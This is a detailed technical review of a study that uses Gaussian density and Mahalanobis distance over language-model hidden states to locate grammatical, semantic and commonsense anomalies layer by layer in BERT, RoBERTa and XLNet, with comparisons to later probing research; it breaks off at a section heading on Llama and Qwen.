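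Li and colleagues applied the procedure to the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which was trained to predict a text's tokens in many different orders. Each model has 12 layers, plus a "layer 0" that contains the tokens' starting vectors, and every layer has its own Gaussian. Unlike a probe, the Gaussian is fitted without labelled examples of good and bad sentences, so it cannot learn to recognise a particular kind of error.

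Adding the tokens' scores is equivalent to multiplying their densities. The product would be the joint density of the sentence's hidden states only if those states were independent, and they are not, because each layer mixes information between tokens. The sum is therefore better understood as a total of the tokens' scores than as the sentence's true improbability.

### From density to distance

The Gaussian's density at a hidden state y with D dimensions is:

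p(y) = exp(−d²/2) / ((2π)^(D/2) · |Σ|^(1/2))

d² = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

The quantity d is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far y lies from the mean, taking into account how much ordinary hidden states vary in that direction. |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix, a single number that reflects the overall spread of the cloud. Taking the negative logarithm of the density gives:

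G = d²/2 + (D/2) log(2π) + (1/2) log|Σ|

Multiplying by 2 and rearranging gives:

d² = 2G − D log(2π) − log|Σ|

The last two terms are the same for every token at a given layer, so G is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. Ranking tokens by G therefore gives the same order as ranking them by distance.

A two-dimensional example shows how this differs from ordinary distance. Suppose the mean is (0, 0), the variances are 4 and 0.25, and the two dimensions do not vary together. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean. But the first lies in the direction in which ordinary points vary widely, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 2²/4 = 1. The second lies in the direction in which they hardly vary, and its squared distance is 2²/0.25 = 16. The determinant is 4 × 0.25 = 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the constant is log(2π), or about 1.84. The scores are then:

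- For (2, 0), G = 0.5 + 1.84 = 2.34.
- For (0, 2), G = 8 + 1.84 = 9.84.

Other researchers had already used this distance to detect inputs unlike a neural network's training data. Li and colleagues cite Alexander Podolskiy and colleagues, who found in 2021 that, for language models, the distance detected such inputs better than methods based on output probabilities.

Layerwise surprisal (G) is based on a probability density, which can exceed 1, so G can be negative and is not on the same scale as the surprisal of a word. A single value of G means little on its own, and Li and colleagues compared paired sentences instead. When both sentences have the same number of tokens, the constants cancel and the difference in G depends only on the distances. If a model splits the anomalous word into two tokens but keeps the matching word in the other sentence whole, the difference also includes the extra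 token's entire score.

### The surprisal gap

The simplest way to summarise a set of pairs is accuracy, the proportion in which the anomalous sentence has the higher layerwise surprisal. But accuracy counts a narrow difference the same as a wide one. Li and colleagues therefore also computed the surprisal gap. For each pair, they subtracted the control sentence's layerwise surprisal from that of the anomalous sentence. They then took the mean of these differences and divided it by their standard deviation:

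surprisal gap = mean of the differences / standard deviation of the differences

Suppose four pairs have differences of 3, 5, 4 and 4. Their mean is 4 and their population standard deviation is about 0.71, so the gap is about 5.7. If the differences are 10, −8, 6 and −4, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is about 7.3 and the gap is only 0.14. Accuracy also separates these two sets, at 100 percent and 50 percent. But it does not separate the first set from differences of 1, 9, 2 and 4, which also have a mean of 4 and an accuracy of 100 percent. Their gap is only 1.3 because they vary much more.

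Multiplying every difference by 10 leaves the gap unchanged, so the gap can be compared across layers whose scores have different ranges. The gap also keeps rising after accuracy has nearly reached its maximum. If the differences followed a bell curve, a gap of 1 would mean an accuracy of about 84 percent, and a gap of 2 about 98 percent.

A tiny difference that recurs in every pair can produce a large gap, so a large gap need not mean a large effect. This matters when comparing template-generated sentences, which closely resemble each other, with the more varied sentences that psycholinguists write by hand. The more varied set can have a smaller gap even if the mean difference is the same.

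Using more pairs makes the estimate of the gap more precise but doesn't systematically change the gap's size. Li and colleagues' test sets range from 30 to 2,000 pairs. If there were no real effect, chance would typically produce gaps of about 0.18 in either direction in the smallest set and about 0.02 in the largest, so small gaps in the smallest sets are weak evidence.

### Validation on BLiMP

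Before comparing kinds of anomaly, Li and colleagues tested whether the method could recognise unacceptable sentences. They used the 67,000 minimal pairs in BLiMP, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. RoBERTa did best, with an accuracy of 0.830 at layer 11. BERT was most accurate at layer 9 and XLNet at layer 6.

The best result in the original BLiMP study was 0.801, from GPT-2's output probabilities. Julian Salazar and colleagues later reached 0.865 with the output probabilities of a larger version of RoBERTa. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that distances between hidden states can identify unacceptable sentences about as well as output probabilities.

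Accuracy fell sharply at the last layer in all three models, so that layer is a poor place to look for anomalies with this method. Li and colleagues suggest that it is specialised for the models' training task of predicting masked tokens. XLNet is not trained with masks in the way BERT is, so it may be more accurate to say that the layer is specialised for predicting tokens in general.

Li and colleagues also varied the amount of ordinary text from 10 to 10,000 sentences. Accuracy stopped improving noticeably after about 1,000 sentences in all three models, which is why they used that number. They then tried other versions of the method on layer 11 of RoBERTa:

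| Version | Accuracy on BLiMP |
|---|---|
| One Gaussian with full covariance | 0.830 |
| Diagonal covariance | 0.755 |
| Spherical covariance | 0.752 |
| Mixture of 2 Gaussians | 0.841 |
| Mixture of 4 Gaussians | 0.836 |
| Mixture of 8 Gaussians | 0.849 |
| Mixture of 16 Gaussians | 0.827 |
| One-class support vector machine, best of three settings | 0.738 |
| Highest token score instead of the sum | 0.773 |
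| Ordinary text from fiction only | 0.840 |
| Ordinary text from news only | 0.828 |
| Ordinary text from academic writing only | 0.797 |
| Ordinary text from speech only | 0.795 |

The type of covariance matrix made a substantial difference. A diagonal matrix keeps the variance of each number in the hidden state but leaves out how the numbers vary together. A spherical matrix also gives them all the same variance, which reduces the method to ordinary distance from the mean.

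A diagonal matrix ignores correlations. Suppose two numbers each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is about 1.05 for the point (1, 1), which fits this pattern, and 20 for (1, −1), which doesn't. With a diagonal matrix, both points have a squared distance of 2.

Research on images suggests why such patterns might matter. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) fitted Gaussians to a network's internal representations of normal images. The directions that varied little among normal images were crucial for separating them from anomalous ones. If language models are similar, a diagonal matrix would miss these directions whenever they combine several of the hidden state's numbers. Li and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that the full matrix performs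 best because it has the most adjustable values.

Gaussian mixtures describe the ordinary hidden states with several overlapping Gaussians instead of one. The best mixture improved accuracy by 0.019, which Li and colleagues judged too little to justify the longer training time. The one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the ordinary examples, did worse than the single Gaussian.

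Using only the highest token score also reduced accuracy. Since all three models process the sentence as a whole, an anomaly can affect the hidden states of several tokens, and the maximum reflects only one of them. The highest score may also belong to an unrelated rare word that both sentences contain.

### Word frequency in the lower layers

Rare words have high scores in the lower layers even when nothing is wrong with the sentence. Li and colleagues computed token scores for another 5,000 sentences from the British National Corpus and correlated them with the logarithm of each token's frequency. The correlation was strong in the lower layers and weakened towards the upper ones. A small correlation remained at the last layer of BERT and RoBERTa, but in XLNet it eventually disappeared.

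Li and colleagues report the correlation between log frequency and score as positive, but by their definitions it should be negative, because rare tokens have low log frequencies and high scores. They also write that frequent tokens lie near the centre of the Gaussian and rare ones at the edge, so they probably reversed the sign of one of the two quantities.

Common words make up most of any text, so the mean and covariance mainly describe them. Plots of RoBERTa's hidden states also show rare tokens in a different region from frequent ones. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier report of the frequency effect in such layers. However, *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) had described a similar arrangement of BERT's word vectors, with frequent words close together near the origin and rare words farther out and more scattered.

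Li and colleagues could not explain why the influence of frequency fades with depth. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, offer a possible reason. They divided the variance of hidden states in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 into variation of the same token across contexts and differences between the averages of different tokens. The share from context grew with depth, so a hidden state in a deep layer depends less on which word it represents and more on the surrounding sentence. This would weaken the influence of frequency, though Yamagiwa and Shimodaira did not test it against Li and colleagues' scores.

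*Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) provides further indirect support. In BERT, the final step that produces word probabilities shifts them according to word frequency, while the hidden states just before that step are almost unrelated to the direction of the shift. BERT's upper layers may therefore have little need to represent frequency. Because this finding concerns direction rather than distance from the centre, it is compatible with the small correlation that remains.

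The frequency effect can look like an early response to an anomaly. In "The cats won't bake", the verb is rarer than in "The cats won't eat", and its starting vector may lie farther from the centre. Layer 0 has not yet combined information from different words, so a surprisal gap there cannot reflect a clash between cats and baking. The frequency difference could also sustain the gap through the next few layers. Minimal pairs cancel the frequencies of the words they share, but not those of the words that differ. Many psycholinguistic experiments match the differing words for frequency, and pairs that differ only by swapping two nouns avoid the problem altogether.

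Another possible correction is to subtract a measure of general rarity. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a "relative" Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a Gaussian fitted to broad text. This separates what is new for a task from what is rare in general. Li and colleagues' reference text is already broad, so they would need a different baseline, perhaps each word's average score in acceptable sentences.

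### Are hidden states Gaussian?

Li and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution. They justified this by noting that the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, and so adds the fewest further assumptions. This makes it a sensible default, but it does not show that hidden states are Gaussian.

The evidence on whether word representations are Gaussian is mixed. *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?* (2021) examined more than 200,000 BERT representations and found that the values in each dimension roughly followed a bell curve, apart from a mismatch in a statistic that is sensitive to extreme values. However, even if each dimension follows a bell curve, the dimensions together may not form a Gaussian. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020), which Li and colleagues cite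 on this point, concedes that word representations are unlikely to be Gaussian. Its illustrated example comes from fastText rather than BERT, and fastText gives every word a single fixed vector.

Extreme values are a more serious problem. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), trained models of this general design have a few coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual, concentrated at one token position. *Softpick* (2025) measured a kurtosis of 33,510 in the hidden states of a model with 340 million parameters. Kurtosis indicates how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The measured figure pools all coordinates, so large differences in scale between them would raise it even if each followed a bell curve. Still, one huge value can greatly inflate the estimated variance of its coordinate,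 and unusual values of that coordinate at other tokens would then hardly increase the distance.

A vector's length can also distort its score. In image models, *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that length strongly affected the Mahalanobis score, whether or not the image was unusual, and that giving all vectors the same length improved detection. BERT and RoBERTa are less exposed to this problem because each layer ends by rescaling the hidden state, which keeps its length fairly constant. GPT-2 rescales at a different point and, as Yamagiwa and Shimodaira point out, does not control the length in this way.

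Mahalanobis distances can be used to test directly whether hidden states are Gaussian. If they are, the squared distances follow a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. *Semantic Volume* (2025) used this fact to check its own representations. With 768 dimensions, the squared distances should average 768 and have a standard deviation of about 39. A much wider spread would be evidence against the Gaussian assumption.

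If the method failed this test, its scores would not be true log probabilities, but they could still be used to compare two sentences, which requires only that anomalies tend to increase the distance. Accuracy on BLiMP shows that they often do, and the small benefit from mixtures suggests that a more flexible shape would not help much.

### Estimating the covariance from 1,000 sentences

Li and colleagues used about 15,000 tokens to estimate a covariance matrix for 768 dimensions, which has 768 × 769 / 2 = 295,296 separate values. Each token supplies 768 numbers, which makes the estimate possible, but it is still noisy. If the true variance were the same in every direction and the tokens were independent, the estimated variances would range from about 0.6 to 1.5 times the true value. Underestimates are a particular problem because the distance formula divides by the variances. Tokens from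 the same sentence are related, so they provide less information than independent tokens would.

Ten sentences contain only about 150 tokens, too few for a 768-dimensional covariance matrix to have an inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every variance, as *PaDiM* (2020) does when finding anomalies in images. The problem is much less severe with 1,000 sentences. Increasing the text to 10,000 sentences brought little further improvement, so estimation noise probably did not limit accuracy on BLiMP. The mixture of 16 Gaussians requires estimating about 4.7 million values from the same text, which may be why it did worse than the mixture of 8.

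### Anomalies the distance can miss

The method detects an anomaly only if the anomaly moves hidden states away from those of ordinary text. In the two-dimensional example, moving a point from (0, 0) to (2, 0) raises its score by 0.5, while an equally long move to (0, 2) raises it by 8. Moving the point from (2, 0) back to (0, 0) lowers the score. An anomaly could therefore change a hidden state considerably and still leave the layerwise surprisal unchanged or even lower it.

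The lower accuracies with academic writing and speech indicate that what counts as ordinary also depends on the reference text. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) used good answers as the reference for detecting untruthful ones from models including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. They fitted Gaussians to the good answers' hidden states, computed each token's distance from them at every layer, and averaged over the tokens. They then trained a linear regression on answers of known quality to combine the layers' scores. This improved on existing methods, so such distances remain informative in newer and larger models, at least with a suitable reference and a regression trained on labelled examples.

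Li and colleagues' method has no such training step. When the method finds no surprisal gap at a layer, that layer may contain no information about the anomaly, or it may represent the anomaly by a change that stays within the normal range. A linear probe could detect that change if it were consistently in the same direction.

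## Do the three kinds of anomaly surface at different layers?

Li and colleagues found that the three kinds of anomaly mostly surfaced at different layers in RoBERTa. Morphosyntactic anomalies raised the model's layerwise surprisal from layer 3 or 4 and semantic anomalies from about layer 9, while commonsense anomalies did not raise it at any layer. However, one set of semantic anomalies surfaced early, and BERT and XLNet showed clear surprisal gaps only for morphosyntactic anomalies. These results come from small models released in 2018 and 2019.

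### Twelve sets of sentence pairs

The experiment had 12 tasks, each with 30 to 2,000 sentence pairs that share the same kind of anomaly. Three tasks used BLiMP's template-generated sentences. The other nine used sentences that psycholinguists wrote for seven human studies. Li and colleagues took only the sentences from those studies, not the brain responses.

- Morphosyntactic anomalies (three tasks): Two BLiMP sets of 2,000 pairs contain agreement errors, such as "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" for "These casseroles disgust Kayla", or "that grocery stores" for "that grocery store". Osterhout and Nicol's 1999 study supplied 90 pairs such as "The cats won't eat the food" and "The cats won't eating the food".
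- Semantic anomalies (five tasks): BLiMP supplied 2,000 pairs such as "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" and "Amanda was respected by some picture". Osterhout and Nicol's 90 sentences also have a semantic version, "The cats won't bake the food". In 90 pairs from a 1995 study by Osterhout and Linda Mobley, a plane "landed" or "laughed" on the runway. In 70 pairs from Liina Pylkkänen and Brian McElree's 2007 study, a pilot "flew" or "amazed" the airplane. Tessa Warren and colleagues' 2015 study supplied 30 pairs, including the hamster that "explored" or "entertained" a backpack.
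- Commonsense anomalies (four tasks): In another 30 pairs from Warren and colleagues, the hamster "lifted" the backpack. Kara Federmeier and Marta Kutas's 34 pairs, from 1999, end with a word from the right category that doesn't fit the story. Someone who has just announced "Checkmate", for example, is getting good at "monopoly" instead of "chess". In 44 pairs from Wing-Yee Chow and colleagues' 2016 study, two nouns swap roles, so that a customer serves a waitress. Thomas Urbach and Kutas's 120 pairs, from 2010, replace a typical participant with an atypical one, as when prosecutors accuse "sheriffs" rather than "defendants" of a crime.

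Li and colleagues kept the grammatical errors simple. They used BLiMP's agreement tests but excluded irregular words and sentences with distractors, such as an extra noun that a model could mistake for the verb's subject. They also left out Osterhout and Nicol's doubly anomalous sentences.

### The order in RoBERTa

For every task, Li and colleagues computed the surprisal gap at each layer from 0 to 12. In RoBERTa, the morphosyntactic tasks had large gaps from layers 3 and 4. The semantic tasks, apart from Pylkkänen and McElree's, had only small gaps before about layer 9. The gaps for the commonsense tasks stayed near zero at every layer. Li and colleagues note that this order agrees with Tenney and colleagues' earlier results for BERT.

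Two of the psycholinguistic studies allow a closer comparison because they put different kinds of anomaly into the same sentence. In one, "eat" in the control sentence "The cats won't eat the food" is replaced with "eating" for a syntactic anomaly or "bake" for a semantic one. At layer 11, RoBERTa's layerwise surprisal was higher for the anomalous sentence than for the control in 100 percent of the syntactic pairs and 84 percent of the semantic pairs. For the hamster sentences in the other study, the figures were 94 percent for semantic anomalies like "entertained" and 75 percent for commonsense anomalies like "lifted", though each figure comes from only about 20 pairs. Differences in length or topic cannot explain these results, because the surrounding words are identical.

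### Hidden states compared with word predictions

Li and colleagues also tested the models' word predictions. They masked the word that differed between the two sentences in each pair and counted the pair as correct if the model gave the acceptable word a higher probability than the anomalous one. They compared the resulting accuracy with that of layerwise surprisal at each model's best layer on BLiMP, which was layer 9 for BERT, layer 11 for RoBERTa and layer 6 for XLNet.

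The table gives both accuracies for each model. An asterisk marks an accuracy not significantly better than guessing (0.5). Chow and colleagues' pairs have no masked-word result because the sentences in each pair differ in two words.

| Task | BERT, hidden states | BERT, masked word | RoBERTa, hidden states | RoBERTa, masked word | XLNet, hidden states | XLNet, masked word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
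| Morphosyntactic: BLiMP, subject and verb | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.957 | 0.827 | 0.584 |
| Morphosyntactic: BLiMP, determiner and noun | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.591 |
| Morphosyntactic: Osterhout and Nicol | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.901 | 0.718 |
| Semantic: BLiMP, animacy | 0.644 | 0.787 | 0.767 | 0.754 | 0.675 | 0.657 |
| Semantic: Pylkkänen and McElree | 0.727 | 0.955 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.636* | 0.727 |
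| Semantic: Warren and colleagues | 0.556* | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 | 0.667* | 0.556* |
| Semantic: Osterhout and Nicol | 0.681 | 0.957 | 0.841 | 1.000 | 0.507* | 0.783 |
| Semantic: Osterhout and Mobley | 0.528* | 1.000 | 0.906 | 0.981 | 0.302* | 0.774 |
| Commonsense: Warren and colleagues | 0.600* | 0.550* | 0.750 | 0.450* | 0.300* | 0.600* |
| Commonsense: Federmeier and Kutas | 0.458* | 0.708* | 0.583* | 0.875 | 0.625* | 0.667* |
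| Commonsense: Chow and colleagues | 0.591* | none | 0.432* | none | 0.568* | none |
| Commonsense: Urbach and Kutas | 0.470* | 0.924 | 0.485* | 0.939 | 0.500* | 0.712 |

The gap between RoBERTa's word predictions and its layerwise surprisal is largest for Urbach and Kutas's pairs. The word predictions favoured the typical participant 93.9 percent of the time, while layerwise surprisal picked out the atypical sentence 48.5 percent of the time, no better than chance. The model therefore had the relevant knowledge, but layerwise surprisal did not reveal it.

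Li and colleagues conclude that the masked-word method does much better than the Gaussian on commonsense tasks, slightly better on semantic tasks and about equally well on morphosyntactic ones. This fits RoBERTa well, but in BERT the difference is just as large for some semantic tasks. BERT's word predictions were right for all of Osterhout and Mobley's pairs, such as "landed" and "laughed", but its layerwise surprisal was right for only 52.8 percent.

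BERT can correctly identify landing as more likely than laughing for a plane, although its surprisal gaps alone might suggest that it can't. RoBERTa's missing commonsense gap could be equally misleading. In *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) trained linear probes on a larger version of RoBERTa, and the probes recognised role reversals from Chow and colleagues' study with roughly 80 to 90 percent accuracy.

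Li and colleagues mention two differences that might explain why the methods give different results. The Gaussian method adds up scores for the whole sentence, while the masked-word method uses a single position. The masked-word method also masks a word in the input, so the hidden states always differ between the two tests.

The masked-word method also measures how well a word fits the rest of its sentence, while the Gaussian method measures how typical a hidden state is of ordinary text. "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime" is an ordinary English sentence, and a corpus of news and fiction contains many unlikely events. The sentence's hidden states could therefore lie well within the normal range, even though "defendants" would be a likelier word than "sheriffs". An error such as "the cats won't eating" is much rarer in published text, so the Gaussian method may be better suited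 to detecting ill-formed sentences than implausible events.

### Exceptions to the order

Pylkkänen and McElree's sentences are semantic anomalies, but their gap appeared in RoBERTa's early layers, as it did for grammatical errors. In their example, "amazed" needs an object with a mind, and an airplane has none. The same is true of "entertained" and the backpack in Warren and colleagues' example, but their set didn't show the early gap. The type of selectional restriction therefore doesn't seem to explain it.

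Word frequency affects scores in the lower layers, so it is another possible cause if verbs like "amazed" are rarer than verbs like "flew". Li and colleagues did not test this for these pairs. Frequency has much less influence at layer 11, so it would not easily explain the 93.2 percent accuracy there. The sentences may therefore produce both an early frequency effect and a later semantic one.

BERT and XLNet are a larger exception. Li and colleagues conclude from the surprisal gaps that only morphosyntactic anomalies move these models' hidden states outside the normal range. However, the accuracies show that semantic anomalies also affected BERT, though much more weakly. BERT did better than chance on three of the five semantic tasks, at 64.4, 68.1 and 72.7 percent, and XLNet reached 67.5 percent on BLiMP's animacy pairs. If the surprisal differences followed a bell curve, an accuracy of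 68.1 percent would correspond to a surprisal gap of about 0.5, compared with about 1.7 for BERT's 95.3 percent on subject-verb agreement.

XLNet's layerwise surprisal was higher for "laughed" than for "landed" in only 30.2 percent of Osterhout and Mobley's pairs, which is significantly worse than guessing. So the anomalies tended to move the model's hidden states closer to those of ordinary text.

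RoBERTa is an exception in the other direction on Warren and colleagues' commonsense pairs, where its layerwise surprisal was right 75 percent of the time, which is above chance, but its word predictions were right only 45 percent of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the poor predictions to the design of the sentences, in which neither the possible nor the impossible verb is very likely. A hamster exploring a backpack is unusual, so a model is unlikely to predict "explored".

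The 75 percent result is weak evidence that RoBERTa's hidden states respond to impossible events. The published fractions imply 15 correct answers out of 20. Guessing would produce a result at least this far from 10, in either direction, about 4 percent of the time, just below the usual 5 percent threshold. But the hidden-state method has 12 commonsense results, so one like this could easily arise by chance.

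### The parallel with brain research

Li and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from only a few experiments, citing the exceptions that overturned the first rule for the N400 and P600. Pylkkänen and McElree's pairs may be a similar exception in RoBERTa. Something other than syntax versus semantics may therefore distinguish anomalies that surface early from those that surface late, and Li and colleagues leave it to later work to identify it.

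The distance between the clashing words may partly explain why the grammatical errors surface in earlier layers. In this experiment, those errors all involve neighbouring or nearly neighbouring words, such as "won't eating" and "casseroles disgusts", and lower layers tend to specialise in word forms and local syntax. But distance alone cannot explain the order, because "cats" and "bake" are also close together in "The cats won't bake the food", and the anomalies in that set did not surface early.

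Li's 2022 thesis, which reprints the study, adds little new data but makes the study's limits clearer. In the discussion, Li explicitly attributes the layer order to RoBERTa, although the thesis abstract still describes it as a finding about language models in general. Li also concedes that XLNet's different behaviour has no satisfactory explanation, because differences between model designs have no obvious connection to linguistic theory. Training many variants of a model, each with one feature changed, could eventually show which features matter. Li sees the lasting contribution of such work as the method, which researchers can apply to newer models, rather than the results for particular models.

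Later summaries sometimes omit the restriction to RoBERTa. For instance, *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026) describes the order as typical of language models.

### Could the method have produced the order?

Most of BLiMP tests grammar, so a model's best layer on BLiMP may not be its best for semantic or commonsense anomalies. XLNet's layer 6 is the most doubtful choice, since semantic anomalies mostly surfaced from layer 9 in RoBERTa. But the surprisal gaps were measured at every layer, and none in XLNet showed a clear response to semantic or commonsense anomalies. The choice of layer may have lowered some accuracies, but it did not create the order in RoBERTa.

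Li and colleagues also excluded about 30 percent of the pairs from the accuracies. To compare the two methods fairly, they kept only pairs in which the differing word was in every model's vocabulary. The missing words tend to be rare, so the accuracies mainly describe common ones. Some datasets lost a larger share of their pairs. The published fractions imply that 66 of Urbach and Kutas's 120 pairs remained, along with 53 of Osterhout and Mobley's 90 and 44 of Pylkkänen and McElree's 70.

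This exclusion probably did not affect the surprisal gaps. Li and colleagues mention it only for the accuracies, and their published code computes the two measures in separate scripts. The gaps may therefore include words that a model splits into several tokens, and splitting a word raises the sentence's total score. If a model splits the anomalous words in a set more often than the acceptable ones, the set could show a gap even in the lowest layers. This might have contributed to the early gap for Pylkkänen and McElree's verbs.

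Adding up scores over the whole sentence makes anomalies harder to detect in long sentences. Suppose an anomaly raises one token's score by 20, while the difference between the anomalous and normal sentences at every other token varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 5. With six other tokens, the total variation has a standard deviation of about 12, so the anomaly's effect is about 1.6 standard deviations. With 24 other tokens, the standard deviation is about 24, and the effect falls to about 0.8 standard deviations.

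This could have weakened the gap for Federmeier and Kutas's pairs, which have two sentences each, compared with BLiMP's short ones. It explains Urbach and Kutas's result poorly, since "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime" has only seven words. It also cannot explain the difference between "eating" and "bake" in the same sentence.

The grammatical errors are also more uniform than the semantic anomalies. In Osterhout and Nicol's set, every grammatical error is a verb ending in "-ing" after a word like "won't", while the semantic anomalies involve many different clashes of meaning. The surprisal gap is larger for consistent differences, so part of the early gap for morphosyntactic anomalies could come from the uniformity of the errors rather than their severity.

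The commonsense sets are small, and many of their contrasts are subtle. "Monopoly" and "chess" are both games, and prosecutors do sometimes accuse sheriffs. Such pairs could produce effects too small for these sets to be likely to detect. If the true accuracy on 20 pairs were 70 percent, the result would be significantly better than chance only about 42 percent of the time. Urbach and Kutas's 66 remaining pairs give firmer evidence that a large effect at layer 11 is unlikely, because RoBERTa got 32 right, which is compatible with a true accuracy between about 37 and 60 percent.

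These objections weaken the commonsense result more than the finding that RoBERTa responds to grammatical errors in earlier layers than to most semantic ones. The grammatical finding comes from larger sets and a comparison within the same sentences, although the uniformity of the errors may have exaggerated it.

### Do the results show separate mechanisms?

Li and colleagues suggest that language models use separate mechanisms to detect different kinds of anomaly. This doesn't follow from the data, because a single mechanism that responds more strongly to some anomalies than to others could make them surface in the same order across the layers.

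For example, suppose a model has one general signal for anomalies, which grows steadily from layer to layer:

surprisal gap at layer L = strength of the anomaly × L/12

Suppose a morphosyntactic anomaly has a strength of 3, a semantic anomaly 1 and a commonsense anomaly 0.1, and researchers notice a gap once it reaches 0.75. The morphosyntactic anomaly then surfaces at layer 3 and the semantic anomaly at layer 9. The commonsense anomaly never surfaces, because its gap is only 0.1 even at layer 12. These assumptions reproduce the order in RoBERTa without separate mechanisms for the three kinds of anomaly.

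RoBERTa's accuracies at layer 11 fit this explanation. They range from 97 to 100 percent for morphosyntactic anomalies, from 77 to 94 percent for semantic ones and from 43 to 75 percent for commonsense ones. The kinds that surface at earlier layers therefore also have stronger effects at layer 11. Pylkkänen and McElree's pairs, the semantic set that surfaced early, also have one of the highest semantic accuracies.

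A reversal between layers would be better evidence for separate mechanisms. If, for example, grammatical errors had the larger gap at layer 4 and semantic anomalies had the larger gap at layer 10, a single scale of anomaly strength could not explain both results. Li and colleagues did not test for this.

Even a reversal would only show a correlation between layers and kinds of anomaly. To identify a mechanism, researchers need to change part of a model's computation and see how its output changes. Hardy and Padó did this with GPT-2 and five newer models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They selected the features that were more active in BLiMP's unacceptable sentences and set them to zero.

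If these features detected violations, removing them should make unacceptable sentences more probable and leave acceptable ones almost unchanged. In GPT-2, removing the features for subject-verb agreement raised the average log probability of unacceptable sentences by 0.26 and that of acceptable sentences by 0.23. For selectional restrictions, the increases were 0.43 and 0.22. The features therefore affected both kinds of sentence, though for selectional restrictions the effect on unacceptable sentences was about twice as large.

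Only one grammatical phenomenon in GPT-2, and none in the other models, met all of Hardy and Padó's criteria with statistical significance. Hardy and Padó also found no features that all the phenomena shared, which counts against a single detector for every violation. This doesn't establish separate detectors for grammar and meaning, because the features they found for either were rarely specific to violations. They acknowledge that their autoencoders may have missed the relevant features or that a detector may be spread over several layers. They did not test commonsense anomalies.

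## Does the order hold with other probes and newer models?

The order partly holds. In six Llama and Qwen models, linear probes came close to their best accuracy at earlier layers for grammatical errors than for false statements about everyday objects. The evidence about violations of selectional restrictions is weaker because a study of them in the newer model Phi-2 included no grammatical errors for comparison. A probe's design can also make information seem to appear at an earlier or later layer than it does.

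### The pipeline in BERT

Before models like BERT, language-processing programs usually labelled each word's part of speech, then analysed the sentence's structure, then worked out who did what to whom. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick found that information for these stages appears in BERT's layers in roughly the same order. They gave a probe a weighted mixture of all the layers and used the learned weights to see which layers it relied on. They also added the layers one at a time and recorded where the probe's answers improved. Information about meaning was spread over more layers than information about syntax, and individual sentences did not always follow the order.

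The order is less clear in other experiments. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) cites one in which the middle layers, not the earliest, were best for labelling parts of speech and dividing sentences into phrases. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) used a probe that also accounted for token positions, training rounds and random seeds. They found stronger regularities than the one between task and layer, and suggested that depth may not be the best way to explain how BERT works.

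### Probing with minimal pairs

Tenney and colleagues' tasks involve analysing ordinary sentences, so their results show where BERT holds information that could reveal an anomaly, but not where an anomaly has an effect. Minimal-pair probing tests for such effects more directly. Researchers train a probe on each layer to tell the acceptable sentences of minimal pairs from the anomalous ones.

In *Decoding Probing*, Linyang He, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the method to GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer version of GPT-2, using the 67 tasks in BLiMP. They represented each sentence by the hidden state of its last token, which can draw on all the preceding words. They measured depth by the first layer at which a probe's F1 score reached 99 percent of its maximum for that task. F1 combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of cases it finds.

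They also trained probes on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, averaging the vectors of all the words in a sentence. The average contains no word order, so a high score suggests that the vocabulary gives the answer away. They excluded the 26 tasks on which GloVe scored above 0.9 and grouped the other 41 into three levels:

- Syntax, such as the structure of questions, needed about 14 layers.
- Morphology, which includes agreement errors such as "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", needed about 16.
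- The interface between syntax and semantics, which includes the misuse of "ever" in "The truck has ever tipped over", needed about 20.

The agreement errors are the closest match to Bai Li and colleagues' morphosyntactic anomalies. Probes for agreement errors came close to their best performance about a third of the way through GPT-2 XL's layers. In RoBERTa, morphosyntactic anomalies first produced a large surprisal gap at layers 3 and 4 of 12. These depths are proportionally similar, but they come from different measures.

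The GPT-2 study does not test the full order, because its levels do not correspond to the three kinds of anomaly. For example, BLiMP's animacy pairs, such as "Amanda was respected by some picture", are semantic anomalies by Bai Li and colleagues' definition, but BLiMP lists them under argument structure, which He and colleagues count as syntax. Sentence complexity may also explain part of the difference between the levels. Across the 41 tasks, the depth at which a probe neared its maximum performance had a correlation of 0.58 with complexity, measured as the depth of the grammatical tree divided by sentence length. Complexity would account for about a third of the variation in probe depth (0.58² ≈ 0.34).

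### Grammar and concepts in Llama and Qwen

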